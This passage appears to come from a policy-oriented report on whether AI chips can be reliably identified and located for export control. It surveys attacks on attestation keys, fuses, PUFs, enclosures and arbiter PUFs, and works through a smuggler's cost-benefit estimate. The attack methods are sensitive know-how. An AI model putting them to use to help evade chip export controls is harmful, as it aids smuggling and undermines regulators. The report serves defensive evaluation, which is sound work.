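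A customer of Nvidia's Confidential Compute has to check the CPU and the GPU separately, using a signed statement from each. Protected software on the CPU is supposed to fetch the GPU's statement from the GPU the customer is actually using.

Chuang and colleagues could use a stolen CPU key to forge the CPU's statement and run any software. They then passed off an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. The customer's checks succeeded even though the work ran without any protection.

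The GPU's signature was genuine, and its private key never left the GPU. If a regulator had sent the challenge, the answer would have correctly identified the GPU in the other computer. The regulator's only mistake would have been to assume that this GPU was in the machine that answered. For location checks, the attack is therefore a relay, which adds delay, and not a clone.

The same board would not work on an AI GPU's memory, because the high-bandwidth memory is in the same package as the die and there is no slot to put a board into. Nvidia also says that its fused key is never exposed to firmware, so the key should not appear in memory. Neither the packaging nor the firmware restriction protects the key from other attacks.

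A newer memory attack works without extracting a key. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a board from $159 of parts that drops selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. On Intel servers, they used it to replace the recorded measurement of a malicious virtual machine with that of a legitimate one. Intel's hardware then signed the false measurement with its real key. A verifier would correctly identify the CPU but be wrong about the software it was running. A regulator who wants to know what a chip is doing, as well as which chip it is, has to worry about both attacks that extract keys and attacks that falsify measurements.

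### "Out of scope"

Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. It had said the same about WireTap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks on servers with an older type of memory. Chuang and colleagues report that AMD takes the same view, and that Intel told them no update could change how current CPUs encrypt memory.

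De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, and that a technician, a supplier or the police could get the brief access an attack needs. The owner of an export-controlled chip can have access to it for years.

Chuang and colleagues report that several services have responded by checking that a CPU is in a secure data centre, or by accepting only individual CPUs that they know to be in one. This helps a customer who has some other evidence of where the hardware is. But a regulator who wants to use the key to locate a chip can't also rely on the chip's location to show that the key is safe.

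### From 40 nanometres to 4

Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell GPUs use processes in the 4-nanometre class. In public tests, no one has read an identity key from a chip this advanced. IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) states that the company had not tried its attack on other processes or other vendors' antifuses.

Zonenberg and colleagues nevertheless expect the physics to apply broadly. A chip can use a fuse only if a programmed bit behaves differently electrically from a blank one, and an instrument might detect that difference. Fuse cells have also shrunk much less than the process names suggest. The RP2350's cells cover about 0.25 square micrometres each, while the FinFET antifuse described earlier covers 0.076. The antifuse is therefore a little over half as wide in each direction, whereas the process names suggest a tenth. Chip makers have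 to find defects in their newest products, so suitable instruments exist.

The practical obstacles are greater on an H100, however. The RP2350 die covers 5.5 square millimetres and comes in a simple package that acid can remove. The H100 die covers about 800 square millimetres and is mounted face down on another piece of silicon, next to its stacks of memory. An attacker has to reach the fuses without breaking the die, then evenly remove layers much thinner than the RP2350's. Small mistakes can ruin the attempt. One preparation method that the IOActive team tried turned every bit in the memory to 1.

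The attacker also has to know what the bits mean. The team mapped the RP2350's memory in three days by writing test patterns into blank chips, which anyone can buy. Nvidia doesn't sell GPUs with blank fuses, although Kate's attack makes this less of an obstacle on the GA100. If the key is encrypted, the attacker has to find and understand the decryption circuit among billions of transistors. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend encrypting the key and giving each device its own. Nvidia doesn't say whether it encrypts its GPU keys.

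These obstacles make a first success more expensive but don't rule it out. An intelligence agency could afford to ruin dozens of GPUs while learning the method, and might never publish it. A commercial smuggler probably couldn't today, but could benefit if someone else developed and sold a repeatable method.

Large packages offer less protection against fault injection, because every chip needs a power supply, which an attacker can disturb. The GA100 is a 7-nanometre die in a package with stacked memory, and neither feature stopped Kate. Designers can add detectors, as Raspberry Pi did, but the contest showed that detectors can miss well-timed faults. It may therefore be more urgent to find out whether a fault can expose an AI chip's key than whether a microscope can.

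### What is one key worth?

The prices for the RP2350 allow a rough estimate of what each extraction would cost a smuggler. The University of Washington charges commercial users $200 an hour for its ion beam and $165 an hour for staff. Assume eight hours of preparation by one person and four hours on the instrument with an operator:

8 × $165 + 4 × ($200 + $165) = $2,780 per key.

Two weeks of development at the full rate would add $29,200, or about $29 per key over 1,000 chips.

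The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* gives the value of an 80-gigabyte A100 as $20,000. No reliable smuggling price is available, so this example assumes that a smuggler can sell the chip abroad for $30,000, a profit of $10,000 before other costs. The ion beam destroys the chip, so the smuggler has nothing to sell, even though the $2,780 cost is less than the assumed profit.

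Suppose someone spends $1 million developing a fault attack that extracts a key in one day of a technician's time ($1,320) and leaves the chip working. For comparison, suppose a maker made the mistake of giving 10,000 chips the same signing key, and an attacker destroyed one of them to read its key by transmission electron microscopy, the most expensive method, for $770,000.

| Attack | Chips smuggled | Extraction cost per chip | Profit per chip |
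|---|---|---|---|
| Ion beam, one key per chip | 0 | $2,780, plus the chip | None |
| Fault attack, one key per chip | 100 | $11,320 | −$1,320 |
| Fault attack, one key per chip | 1,000 | $2,320 | $7,680 |
| Electron microscope, one key for all chips | 10,000 | $79 | $9,921 |

The fault attack breaks even at about 115 chips, based on invented figures. Doubling the development cost only doubles the number of chips needed, which would not stop a large smuggling operation. But if each extraction cost more than $10,000 or ruined the chip, the attack would never pay, however many chips the smuggler had.

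IOActive similarly concludes that its attack adds no significant risk for products with a separate secret in each device, but substantial risk for products that share a secret. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this danger on Secret Network, a blockchain service whose participants all hold the same master key inside protected hardware. They could extract one participant's private key, use it to obtain the master key, and read everything the network was supposed to keep confidential.

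An AI chip with its own identity key can still depend on secrets shared with other chips, such as a wrapping key for its fuses or a key for its debugging mode. An attacker who learned one of these secrets could not impersonate every chip at once, but could find it routine, rather than difficult, to extract a chip's identity key. A regulator should therefore ask the maker which secrets its chips share, and should pay an independent laboratory to try to extract a key from a chip and leave the chip working.

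## Can a PUF be read out or cloned, and does tampering destroy it?

An owner with an ion beam can read a fused key from an unpowered chip because the bits are always there. PUF vendors give two reasons why a PUF should be safer. First, an SRAM PUF has no bits until the chip starts, so a microscope would find nothing in an unpowered die. Bijnens and van der Leest add that even in a working chip, the key exists only briefly, while the chip needs it. Second, cutting into the chip should disturb the small differences between transistors that the key depends on, destroying the key before the attacker can read it. *Secret Key Agreement with Physical Unclonable Functions* (2020), for example, states that invasive attacks permanently change the outputs of SRAM, ring-oscillator and arbiter PUFs.

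It is true that an unpowered PUF holds no key, but the owner of an AI chip can simply switch it on.

### Reading the bits of a running chip

Silicon lets infrared light through, so an infrared laser can reach the transistors from the back of the die without touching the wiring on the front. The laser warms one spot at a time, which changes the chip's supply current by a few billionths of an ampere. The change depends on whether the transistor at that spot is on or off, so scanning an SRAM produces a picture of its ones and zeros.

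*Invasive PUF Analysis* (Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues, 2013) reports reading SRAM PUFs on two microcontrollers this way, with about 500 bytes recovered from one and 900 from the other, each in a single scan. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* (Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, 2014), from the same group at the Technical University of Berlin, shows a similar picture of a 180-nanometre microcontroller. An attacker could recover the PUF's full response from that picture. All three demonstrations used ordinary microcontrollers, which lack the defences of a commercial security chip.

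The Berlin group's microscope costs $500,000 to $1 million. In *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout*, Krachenfels, Dietz and colleagues (2020) got similar results for less than $110,000 by adapting a cheaper laser station. Scanning a kilobyte of memory took 43 minutes, compared with about five on the expensive microscope, and part of the image was blurred because the chip drifted out of position. They also read a 256-bit key in seven minutes from the small battery-backed SRAM of a much newer FPGA. That key did not come from a PUF, but the method works on any SRAM cell that is large enough and quiet enough.

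The chip must be powered on but halted, because normal activity drowns out the signal. Nedospasov and colleagues managed to halt even an Infineon security controller with its memory contents intact. The PUF's bits must also be in memory at that moment, so a chip that reads its PUF, derives the key and immediately switches the PUF off leaves an attacker very little time. But a chip that stores the inverted pattern to slow ageing keeps a copy of the secret in the same cells for months.

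Unlike the ion-beam attack on fuses, a laser scan can leave the chip working, and a smuggler needs a working chip. A PUF rules out attacks on unpowered chips, but it still has to produce its bits when the chip is running. For location checks, a PUF's advantage over a fused key is therefore smaller than the vendors' argument suggests.

### Bits that outlast a power cut

Another attack works without opening the package. SRAM cells keep their contents briefly after the power goes off, some longer than others. After a very short power cut, some cells show their natural start-up value, while others still hold the last value the chip wrote to them.

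In their 2013 paper *On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs*, Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann found that the memories on two 65-nanometre test chips took about two milliseconds to lose their contents completely after a power cut. An attacker can work out the PUF's bits a few at a time by comparing the chip's outputs after power cuts of different lengths. For a simple design with a 128-bit key, they estimated the calculation would take one processor about two months, and several processors could share the work. The attacker needs a precise pulse generator and control of the chip's power supply, which the owner of an AI chip has.

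The attack works only if the chip overwrites the PUF's memory with known data, as happens when other software uses the same memory. The chip must also give an answer when its PUF reading is wrong. Oren and colleagues say that using a separate memory for the PUF or waiting until the old data has gone would prevent the attack, but they considered both impractical for tiny devices such as medical implants. A few extra milliseconds don't matter for an AI server that takes minutes to start, although a cold chip would have to wait longer because cold memory keeps its data longer. A chip that checks its helper data and stops after a failed check should also give the attacker far less to compare. A well-designed AI chip can avoid this attack, but a regulator would need to check that it does.

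### Making a second chip with the same bits

Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) made a physical copy of a PUF. According to *Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018), they recovered the original's start-up values from the faint light that its transistors emit. They then used a focused ion beam to disable or trim individual transistors on a second microcontroller of the same model, so that each memory cell started with the value they wanted. The second chip gave the same response as the first, and its memory still worked normally.

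Armknecht and colleagues call this selective cloning. The Berlin group edited the transistors after manufacturing, so it didn't need to control where irregularities fell during production.

Error correction makes a PUF easier to copy. Two chips with 8,000-cell PUFs differ in about half of their cells, so making one a perfect copy of the other would take about 4,000 edits. Bijnens and van der Leest say their product can rebuild its key with 25% of the bits wrong. A copy of such a chip could leave 2,000 cells wrong, so it would need only about 2,000 edits.

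Ring-oscillator PUFs can also be physically cloned without an ion beam. Cook, Thompson and colleagues did this in 2022 with two FPGAs, in *Cloning the Unclonable*. They aged selected oscillators in the second chip until comparing them gave the same results as in the first. The aging came mainly from bias temperature instability, which also slowly wears out a PUF in normal use. The two chips' 128-bit responses differed in 55 bits at the start, in two after one day and in none after two days. In a second experiment, the team inverted all 128 bits of a chip's response, also in two days. The changes did not noticeably fade over five days of ordinary use.

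The researchers deliberately chose a design that compares only the fastest and slowest oscillator in each group of eight, which should make the bits hard to change. The attacker needs a standard power supply, the target's response, and the exact position and wiring of every oscillator. The attacker must also fill the second chip with heat-producing circuits, which is possible on an FPGA because its user can configure the logic. An AI accelerator's circuits are fixed, so its owner couldn't copy the method directly.

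A careful inspector could recognise the copy, because the oscillators that the team slowed down ran on average 0.2 megahertz below their neighbours before the ageing and 2.7 megahertz below them afterwards.

A smuggler who has read the PUF's bits can deceive a distant landmark with a laptop instead of a physical copy. The physical copies matter more for in-person inspections, where an inspector might read a chip's PUF and compare it with a record. Because such copies can be made, a matching PUF response doesn't prove that a die is original.

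### Reading the key after it leaves the PUF

However well a chip protects its PUF cells, it has to pass the key through registers to use it. Registers are small circuits that hold a few bits while the chip works on them. A fused key passes through similar registers.

In *No Place to Hide* (2016), Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues read such registers with a different laser technique, in which the reflected light varies with the voltage inside the chip. On a 60-nanometre FPGA with a model of a PUF-wrapped key, they recovered the wrapped key, the PUF key and the unwrapped key. Each was only eight bits long, so the attack demonstrated the principle but did not extract a full-length key from a product. They could also measure the frequency of a single ring oscillator. An attacker who measured all the oscillators in a ring-oscillator PUF could predict its bits.

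The signal is weak, so the attacker's equipment has to average it over many restarts. A reliable PUF makes this possible because it produces the same key every time. As countermeasures, Lohrke and colleagues suggest scrambling the order of the registers or giving them random values after each reset. They doubt that light sensors on the chip would notice the laser, because its wavelength is too long for silicon to detect.

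The attacker must know roughly where the registers are. On an FPGA, the design files may reveal this. On an AI chip, the attacker would have to find a small security block among billions of transistors, as they would when attacking an encrypted fused key.

### Does tampering change the bits?

None of these laser attacks destroyed the PUF. Helfmeier and colleagues argued in 2014 that this is unsurprising, because the measures that make a PUF reliable also make it less sensitive to an intruder. Vendors want a PUF to give the same key despite changes in temperature and supply voltage, so they choose circuits that such changes barely affect and add error correction for the bits that still change. The same paper reports that up to 99% of a die's thickness can be removed without changing the response of an SRAM PUF. On a die 750 micrometres thick, that would leave 7.5 micrometres.

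The argument is not conclusive, because a circuit could tolerate heat and still be sensitive to cutting, but the available measurements support it. Lohrke and colleagues cite chip industry tests in which removing the package and thinning the silicon had a negligible effect on ring oscillators. They also note that experiments had by then confirmed tamper evidence against fully invasive attacks only for optical PUFs, such as Pappu's token, and for PUFs made from a protective coating.

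The statement in *Secret Key Agreement with Physical Unclonable Functions* rests on the argument that an invasive attack alters the nanometre-scale features that determine the PUF's outputs. This is reasonable if the attacker has to cut through the PUF's transistors. But the transistors occupy only a thin layer at the front of the die, and a laser aimed from the back doesn't cut them. The attacks on registers don't need to touch the PUF.

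Error correction also lets a key survive some tampering. If a chip can correct errors in 25% of its bits, tampering has to change more than a quarter of the cells before the key is lost. Choosing strongly skewed cells or deliberately increasing their mismatch, as is done to counter ageing, makes the cells even harder to disturb. A regulator who requires a PUF that never fails in a data centre is therefore also asking for one that is less likely to lose its key when someone tampers with it.

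O'Gara and colleagues also conclude that SRAM PUFs do not protect the rest of the chip against tampering.

### The vendors' reply

Bijnens and van der Leest dispute that this is a weakness in practice. They say that specialist laboratories and customers' security teams have attacked the Synopsys PUF with electron microscopes, lasers, focused ion beams and probes without success. Measurements of side effects such as power use also revealed nothing sensitive.

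They don't name the laboratories, the chips or the transistor size, and they don't link to a test report. An outsider can't tell whether the testers scanned the back of the die, how long they had, or whether they attacked the registers as well as the memory.

Both accounts may be accurate. The published attacks targeted simple demonstrations, and Synopsys adds countermeasures to its product. However, Synopsys sells the PUF as a circuit design or as software that customers can add to existing chips with a firmware update. Other companies make the chip around the PUF, so a successful test on a smart card would be weak evidence that the PUF is secure on a GPU. The public evidence is also narrow, because most of the laser results come from researchers at one university. A regulator would need a report on the actual AI chip from a laboratory that the vendor did not choose.

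### How close are these results to an AI chip?

The target chips are much older than current AI processors, as the approximate dates in this table show.

| Result | Chip | Process | Process new around | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical clone of an SRAM PUF | Atmel ATmega328P microcontroller | about 600 nm | 1995 | Focused ion beam and light-emission microscope |
| Laser picture of SRAM start-up values | Texas Instruments MSP430 microcontroller | 180 nm | 1999 | Laser microscope; later a set-up for under $110,000 |
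| SRAM PUF bits from short power cuts | Two TSMC test chips | 65 nm | 2006 | Pulse generator and about two months of computing |
| Keys read from registers | Altera Cyclone IV FPGA | 60 nm | 2009 | Laser-probing microscope and the registers' location |
| Physical clone of a ring-oscillator PUF | Two Xilinx Artix-7 FPGAs | 28 nm | 2011 | Power supply and the full PUF design |
| Battery-backed key, not from a PUF | Xilinx UltraScale FPGA | 20 nm | 2014 | The same set-up for under $110,000 |

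The 20-nanometre result is less advanced than it looks because, as Krachenfels and colleagues note, the battery-backed cells were about three micrometres wide, roughly ten times the size expected for that process. They expect the laser to work on cells at least as small as two micrometres with an ordinary lens, and 0.47 micrometres with a special lens that touches the silicon. Image processing might halve that to about 0.24. TSMC's densest memory cell at 5 nanometres covers about 0.021 square micrometres, and a square of that area is only 0.145 micrometres wide. The cells in an H100 are probably of similar size, so this technique probably could not tell them apart. Krachenfels and colleagues add that FinFETs might also respond differently to the laser.

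Registers are larger than memory cells and may be easier to probe. Lohrke and colleagues cite work that used a special lens to probe single transistors at 14 nanometres. Shorter wavelengths would show finer detail, but the attacker would first have to thin the silicon to 10 micrometres or less. The Berlin group's measurements suggest that an SRAM PUF could survive this thinning.

Editing transistors to make a physical clone seems less practical. Petrie (2025) notes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that most common ion-beam tools cannot resolve features below 7 nanometres.

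The packaging of an AI chip makes laser attacks easier in one respect. An H100 die sits face down, which makes its fuses hard to reach from the front. But the back of the silicon, the side attacked with a laser, faces the cooler. The UltraScale FPGA was also mounted face down, and Krachenfels and colleagues scanned it without preparing the chip. On a GPU, an attacker would have to remove the cooler and any lid, then find another way to keep the chip from overheating.

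No published experiment appears to have read or cloned a PUF on a chip in the 4-nanometre class. The results on older chips are therefore better evidence of what a PUF doesn't guarantee than of what an attack would cost today. If a $110,000 set-up did work on an AI chip, using it on 1,000 chips would bring the equipment cost to $110 per chip, and the chips could still be sold afterwards.

### Making the key from the protection itself

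An attacker can reach an SRAM PUF without damaging it because the chip's outer layers don't affect its key. A coating PUF makes the key depend on those layers. The manufacturer covers the die with a material containing randomly scattered particles, and metal sensors underneath measure how the particles affect capacitance. The chip derives its key from these measurements, so drilling through the coating changes the key by changing the capacitance.

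Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues described such a coating in 2006, in *Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings*. Their experiments indicated that an invasive attack would reveal little about the key. Helfmeier and colleagues exempt coating PUFs from their criticism and expect that an attacker would be limited to less invasive methods.

However, a coating on the front of the die doesn't stop a laser from the back. On an AI chip, the protection would have to cover the side that carries away the heat. Krachenfels and colleagues describe one possible defence, an opaque layer on the back with light sources and sensors in the silicon to check that it is still there, since an attacker can polish off a plain layer. The sensors use too much power for a device that runs on a small battery, but that would hardly matter for a GPU while it is on. Someone would still have to show that the layer conducts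 enough heat.

The same idea works on a larger scale. A cover or box around the electronics can contain a fine mesh of conductors whose capacitances vary randomly from one box to the next. When the system starts, a circuit inside measures the mesh and derives a key, which it uses to decrypt the stored secrets. It then keeps monitoring the mesh, and erases the key and the decrypted data if someone breaks in. O'Gara and colleagues see the main benefit as protection without a battery. If someone cuts the cover while the power is off, the measurements differ at the next start and the stored secrets can't be decrypted.

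Vincent Immler, one of O'Gara's co-authors, had earlier built covers of this kind with other researchers. They made the covers from ordinary flexible circuit board, measured 115 of them, and tested them with physical attacks and changes in the environment. Tamper evidence is much better supported for these covers than for SRAM PUFs, though the covers were made for circuit boards, not for processors that use hundreds of watts.

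A cover's key identifies the cover, not the die inside it. For export controls, the designer has to link the two, for example by making the chip's identity key available only when both the die's own secret and the cover's key are correct.

### Meshes with batteries

In the more established approach, a battery inside the enclosure powers a circuit that monitors the mesh at all times, even in storage, and erases the key if a conductor breaks or two conductors touch. Some commercial hardware security modules already do this. The key can come from any source, including a random number generator.

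This kind of design keeps a secret in memory when everything else is off, so its safety depends on the mesh keeping attackers out. Researchers have extracted a battery-backed key from an UltraScale FPGA, which has no such mesh.

As an alternative to a mesh, O'Gara and colleagues' report describes sending radio waves through the inside of a metal case and monitoring changes in how they reflect. Staat and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it in a running server. Over ten days, it reliably detected a needle one millimetre thick pushed 40 millimetres into the case. Under ideal conditions, it detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick at a depth of 16 millimetres. The server's fans and moving air may explain much of the difference.

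### What an enclosure would mean for a data centre

O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures around individual chips, servers or whole racks. They warn that most research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, so it may not carry over to AI hardware.

Cooling is the most obvious obstacle. An enclosure has to let out hundreds of watts of heat per chip without giving an attacker a way in. Air cooling needs vents and liquid cooling needs pipes, and the mesh has to go around these openings. A larger enclosure has more room for indirect air paths, but also more surface to protect.

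Designs with batteries must keep monitoring for tampering during shipping, storage and restarts. If the battery runs out, the system must either erase the key, which harms an honest owner, or keep it, which gives an attacker an easy way to attack. A PUF-based cover avoids this choice. For designs with batteries, O'Gara and colleagues suggest using several in layers, so that removing an outer one starts a countdown long enough for maintenance before an inner one triggers the tamper response.

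Repairs become harder because the owner can't open the enclosure to replace a faulty part. Someone the regulator trusts would have to do the work or reseal the enclosure and enrol it again. The problem is worse when the enclosure holds a whole server, because a broken fan could put eight working GPUs out of service.

False alarms are another drawback. Suppose each enclosure has one false alarm every 100 years on average. A data centre with 100,000 chips in separate enclosures would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. With eight chips per enclosure, it would have only 125 a year, but each would affect eight chips and might interrupt a training run on thousands more. A smuggler could also blame a false alarm for a missing identity, just as they could blame a worn-out PUF key.

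O'Gara and colleagues give no price for an enclosure. They argue that because AI chips are already so expensive, protective features might add only a small percentage to the price, though that increase would also have to cover research and testing. Delay may be a bigger problem than the price of materials, because changes to the chip itself could take several years to reach production, while more unprotected chips enter use. An enclosure for existing servers could arrive sooner, but each one would need a trusted installation.

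The right response to a break-in depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. Erasing the identity key stops an owner from copying it but not from using the chip. O'Gara and colleagues list harsher options, such as deleting a key that the chip needs to start, blowing fuses that hold essential settings, or destroying the die with a thin layer of reactive material. With any of these, the owner could lose the processor as well as its identity because of a false alarm.

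Petrie proposes an off-switch that works without storing any secrets on the chip. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would disable part of the chip unless it regularly received a signed licence. The blocks need only the regulator's public key to check the signature, so there would be no secret to extract. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100, and lists secure enclosures as an additional layer. The off-switch could make a stolen chip useless, but it wouldn't let a remote verifier identify the chip.

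## Can a chip be recognised by its behaviour, without a secret key?

An attacker who extracts a fused key or reads out an SRAM PUF gets a short string of bits that can be used to impersonate the chip from any computer. A challenge-response PUF is meant to avoid this by identifying the chip from its behaviour, so that there is no key to steal. The verifier sends the circuit a challenge, and the response depends on how that chip's transistors behave.

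The standard example is a bank card. *An Attack on PUF-based Session Key Exchange and a Hardware-based Countermeasure*, by Rührmair, Jaeger and Algasinger, traces it back to the first work on PUFs. Before issuing the card, the bank measures the card's responses to random challenges and keeps the list of challenges and responses secret. When a customer puts the card into a terminal, the bank sends it some challenges from the list and compares its responses with the recorded ones. The card stores no secret. The scheme also doesn't assume that a mathematical problem is hard, so a quantum computer that could break a GPU's elliptic-curve key would be no help against it.

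The scheme is secure only if nobody can predict the answer to a new challenge from the answers to old ones. Most designs that fit on a chip have failed to meet this requirement.

### Two signals in a race

In an arbiter PUF, a pulse enters two paths at the same moment. The paths run through a chain of stages, typically 64 or 128, and the challenge has one bit for each stage. The two signals go straight through a stage if its bit is +1 and swap paths if it is −1. At the end, a small circuit called the arbiter outputs one bit that depends on which signal arrived first. With 64 stages there are 2⁶⁴ challenges, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 500,000 years.

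But a simple sum describes all the answers. Let Dᵢ be the time by which the upper signal trails the lower one after stage i. Manufacturing variation adds a small difference at each stage, sᵢ if the signals go straight and tᵢ if they swap:

straight: Dᵢ = Dᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ

swapped: Dᵢ = −Dᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ

The minus sign is there because swapping the signals turns a lead into a lag. With cᵢ for the challenge bit, both cases fit into one equation:

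Dᵢ = cᵢ(Dᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ) + bᵢ, where aᵢ = (sᵢ − tᵢ)/2 and bᵢ = (sᵢ + tᵢ)/2.

Substituting each stage into the next gives, after n stages,

Dₙ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + wₙ₊₁.

Here xᵢ is the product of the challenge bits from stage i to the end, which anyone can calculate. The weights are wᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ₋₁ (with b₀ = 0) and wₙ₊₁ = bₙ. They are fixed for a given chip, apart from noise and ageing.

A three-stage PUF might have weights of 2, −1, 3 and 0.5 picoseconds. The challenge (+1, −1, −1) gives x₁ = +1, x₂ = +1 and x₃ = −1, so D = 2 − 1 − 3 + 0.5 = −1.5, and the upper signal wins. Changing only the last bit to +1 reverses the sign of every x, so D = −2 + 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the lower signal wins. All of this PUF's answers come from these four weights, even though the answers look erratic. A 64-stage PUF's answers come from 65 weights.

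### Learning the weights

An attacker learns from each recorded answer whether one known combination of the weights is positive or negative. After enough answers, only a narrow range of weights fits them all. The attacker can find such weights with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It starts from random weights, uses 1/(1 + e⁻ᴰ) as the probability that the lower signal wins, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the recorded answers more likely.

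A team led by Rührmair published the first broad study of these attacks in 2010. The extended version, Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues (2013), in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, added tests on real chips. For a simulated 64-stage arbiter PUF, 640 challenge-answer pairs were enough to predict 95% of new answers, 2,555 pairs gave 99%, and 18,050 gave 99.9%. The last of these took 0.6 seconds of computing. As a rule of thumb, the number of pairs needed is

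0.5 × (n + 1) / error rate,

so doubling the length of the chain only doubles the attacker's work.

Real chips were hardly any harder to model. The team built ten arbiter PUFs on FPGAs and ten on custom 45-nanometre chips, and training on 6,500 challenge-response pairs gave 99% accuracy on both, again in under a second. Changing the supply voltage by 5% altered about 5% of the FPGAs' answers and 3% of the custom chips'. A verifier has to tolerate that many errors from a genuine chip, so a model that is wrong about 1% of the time would pass more easily than the chip itself.

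The owner of an AI chip could easily collect the challenge-response pairs. Most of these circuits can answer millions of challenges a second, and usually nothing prevents whoever holds the chip from sending them. The finished model only adds up 65 numbers, so a laptop in Tokyo could answer a landmark's challenge at least as fast as the chip it imitated.

### Racing several chains at once

Designers responded by making the relationship more complex. An XOR arbiter PUF runs several chains on the same challenge and outputs 1 if an odd number of them give 1. The attacker sees only the combined answer and has to work out all the chains together. For a while this seemed to be enough to prevent attacks. *A Fast Deep Learning Method for Security Vulnerability Study of XOR PUFs* (2020) reviews the attacks of the following decade and adds a faster one. The table combines its figures with those of Rührmair's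 team. Times are for one processor core unless noted.

| Year | Chains and stages | Pairs | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4 × 64, simulated | 12,000 | 4 minutes | 99% accuracy |
| 2010 | 6 × 64, simulated | 200,000 | 31 hours | 99% accuracy |
| 2010 | 5 × 128, simulated | 500,000 | 17 hours | 99% accuracy |
| 2013 | 5 × 64, 45 nm chips | 78,000 | 18 minutes | 99% accuracy |
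| 2015 | 8 × 64 | 150 million | 6 hours on 16 cores | Half of the attempts succeeded |
| 2015 | 9 × 64 | 350 million | 37 hours on 16 cores | 2 of 8 attempts succeeded |
| 2020 | 9 × 64 | 20 million or fewer | 10 minutes on a laptop | Every attempt succeeded |

The improvement in 2020 came from a small neural network whose structure suited the problem. Collecting the pairs took longer than the attack. The test set-up delivered a million pairs in ten minutes over a slow serial cable, so 20 million would take a little over three hours. The attacks in *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs* (2022) needed about a tenth as many pairs as earlier attacks, on real chips as well as in simulation.

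Designers can't simply keep adding chains, because one wrong chain makes the combined answer wrong. If each chain errs 5% of the time, the output of k chains is wrong with probability

(1 − 0.9ᵏ) / 2,

which is 20% for five chains and 31% for nine. Pure guessing is wrong 50% of the time, so the verifier needs ever more questions to tell a genuine chip from a coin toss.

The errors also help the attacker. *Modeling Strong Physically Unclonable Functions with Metaheuristics* (2022) explains that an attacker can repeat each challenge and note which answers flip. A flip probably means that the two signals in some chain arrived almost together. This reveals something about that chain's delays, which the XOR was supposed to hide, and can let the attacker work on one chain at a time.

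Rührmair and colleagues suggested a design with eight chains of 512 stages, which their own attacks could not break at the time. *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels* later described an attack that combines a learned model with measurements of the chip's power use or timing. The attack worked on FPGAs for up to 16 chains of 512 stages.

Other variants have also been broken. In a feed-forward arbiter PUF, the result of the race partway along the chain sets a later stage. Using 50,000 pairs, Rührmair's team predicted about 99% of the answers of one with 128 stages and eight such loops. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Interpose PUF was introduced in 2018 and broken in 2020, and that a more complicated feed-forward design introduced in 2020 was broken in 2024. Some of the broken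 designs had passed standard tests of randomness. Fei and colleagues therefore want to stop relying on failed attacks as evidence of security. Their method considers all the PUFs that would have given the answers seen so far, and estimates how strongly those PUFs agree on the next answer. They applied it to a newer design, the Configurable Tristate PUF, which nobody has yet broken.

### Hiding the answers

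A chip can also hash its raw answers before releasing them, a design called a controlled PUF, so that an attacker has no raw answers to fit a model to. Rührmair and colleagues agree that this stops modelling as long as nobody can tap the signals between the PUF and the hash. However, the chip must correct every error before hashing, so it needs helper data, as a key-generating PUF does, and is exposed to the same attacks on that data.

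The owner can still measure the delays inside the chip directly. In *Physical Characterization of Arbiter PUFs*, Tajik, Dietz and colleagues did this using the faint infrared light that transistors emit when they switch. They thinned and polished the back of a 180-nanometre programmable chip and timed the light from the last stage to within about 6 picoseconds. The method needs neither the challenges nor the answers, and the number of measurements grows only in proportion to the number of stages. The equipment cost about €30,000. Their test circuit had only eight stages and was made on an old process, so the result shows that the attack can work but is weaker evidence of what it would cost on a modern chip.

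Given this record, it would be hard to justify building an arbiter PUF into an AI chip so that a regulator can identify the chip when its owner is hostile. Doing so would also not help identify chips already in data centres.

### A race inside a GPU

GPUs of the same model differ slightly even without a special circuit, and software can measure some of these differences. Tee and Happel want to use them for location checks. Before a chip is sold, a trusted party would run a measuring program on it many times and record the results. Later, a landmark would send the chip a request to run the program again, compare the result with the record and time the response.

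Their program makes parts of a GPU compete for access to one shared counter in memory, which handles one request at a time. In an Nvidia H200, these parts are the 132 streaming multiprocessors, units that each run many threads (sequences of instructions within a program).

1. The program first warms up the GPU.
2. In each round, one thread on each multiprocessor waits for a short time and then adds one to the counter.
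3. The thread records the value it found there, which shows how many others got there first.
4. Every few rounds, the program makes all the multiprocessors wait for each other, which disturbs the order further.
5. The recorded values from all the multiprocessors, strung together, are the fingerprint.

The landmark's challenge is a number called the seed. It determines which thread competes on each multiprocessor and how long that thread waits, and both change from round to round. Without a seed, the owner could record one fingerprint and replay it indefinitely.

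Tee and Happel measure the distance between two fingerprints by adding up the absolute differences between corresponding values. If three multiprocessors have the values 0, 2, 1 on one GPU and 1, 2, 0 on another, the distance is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.

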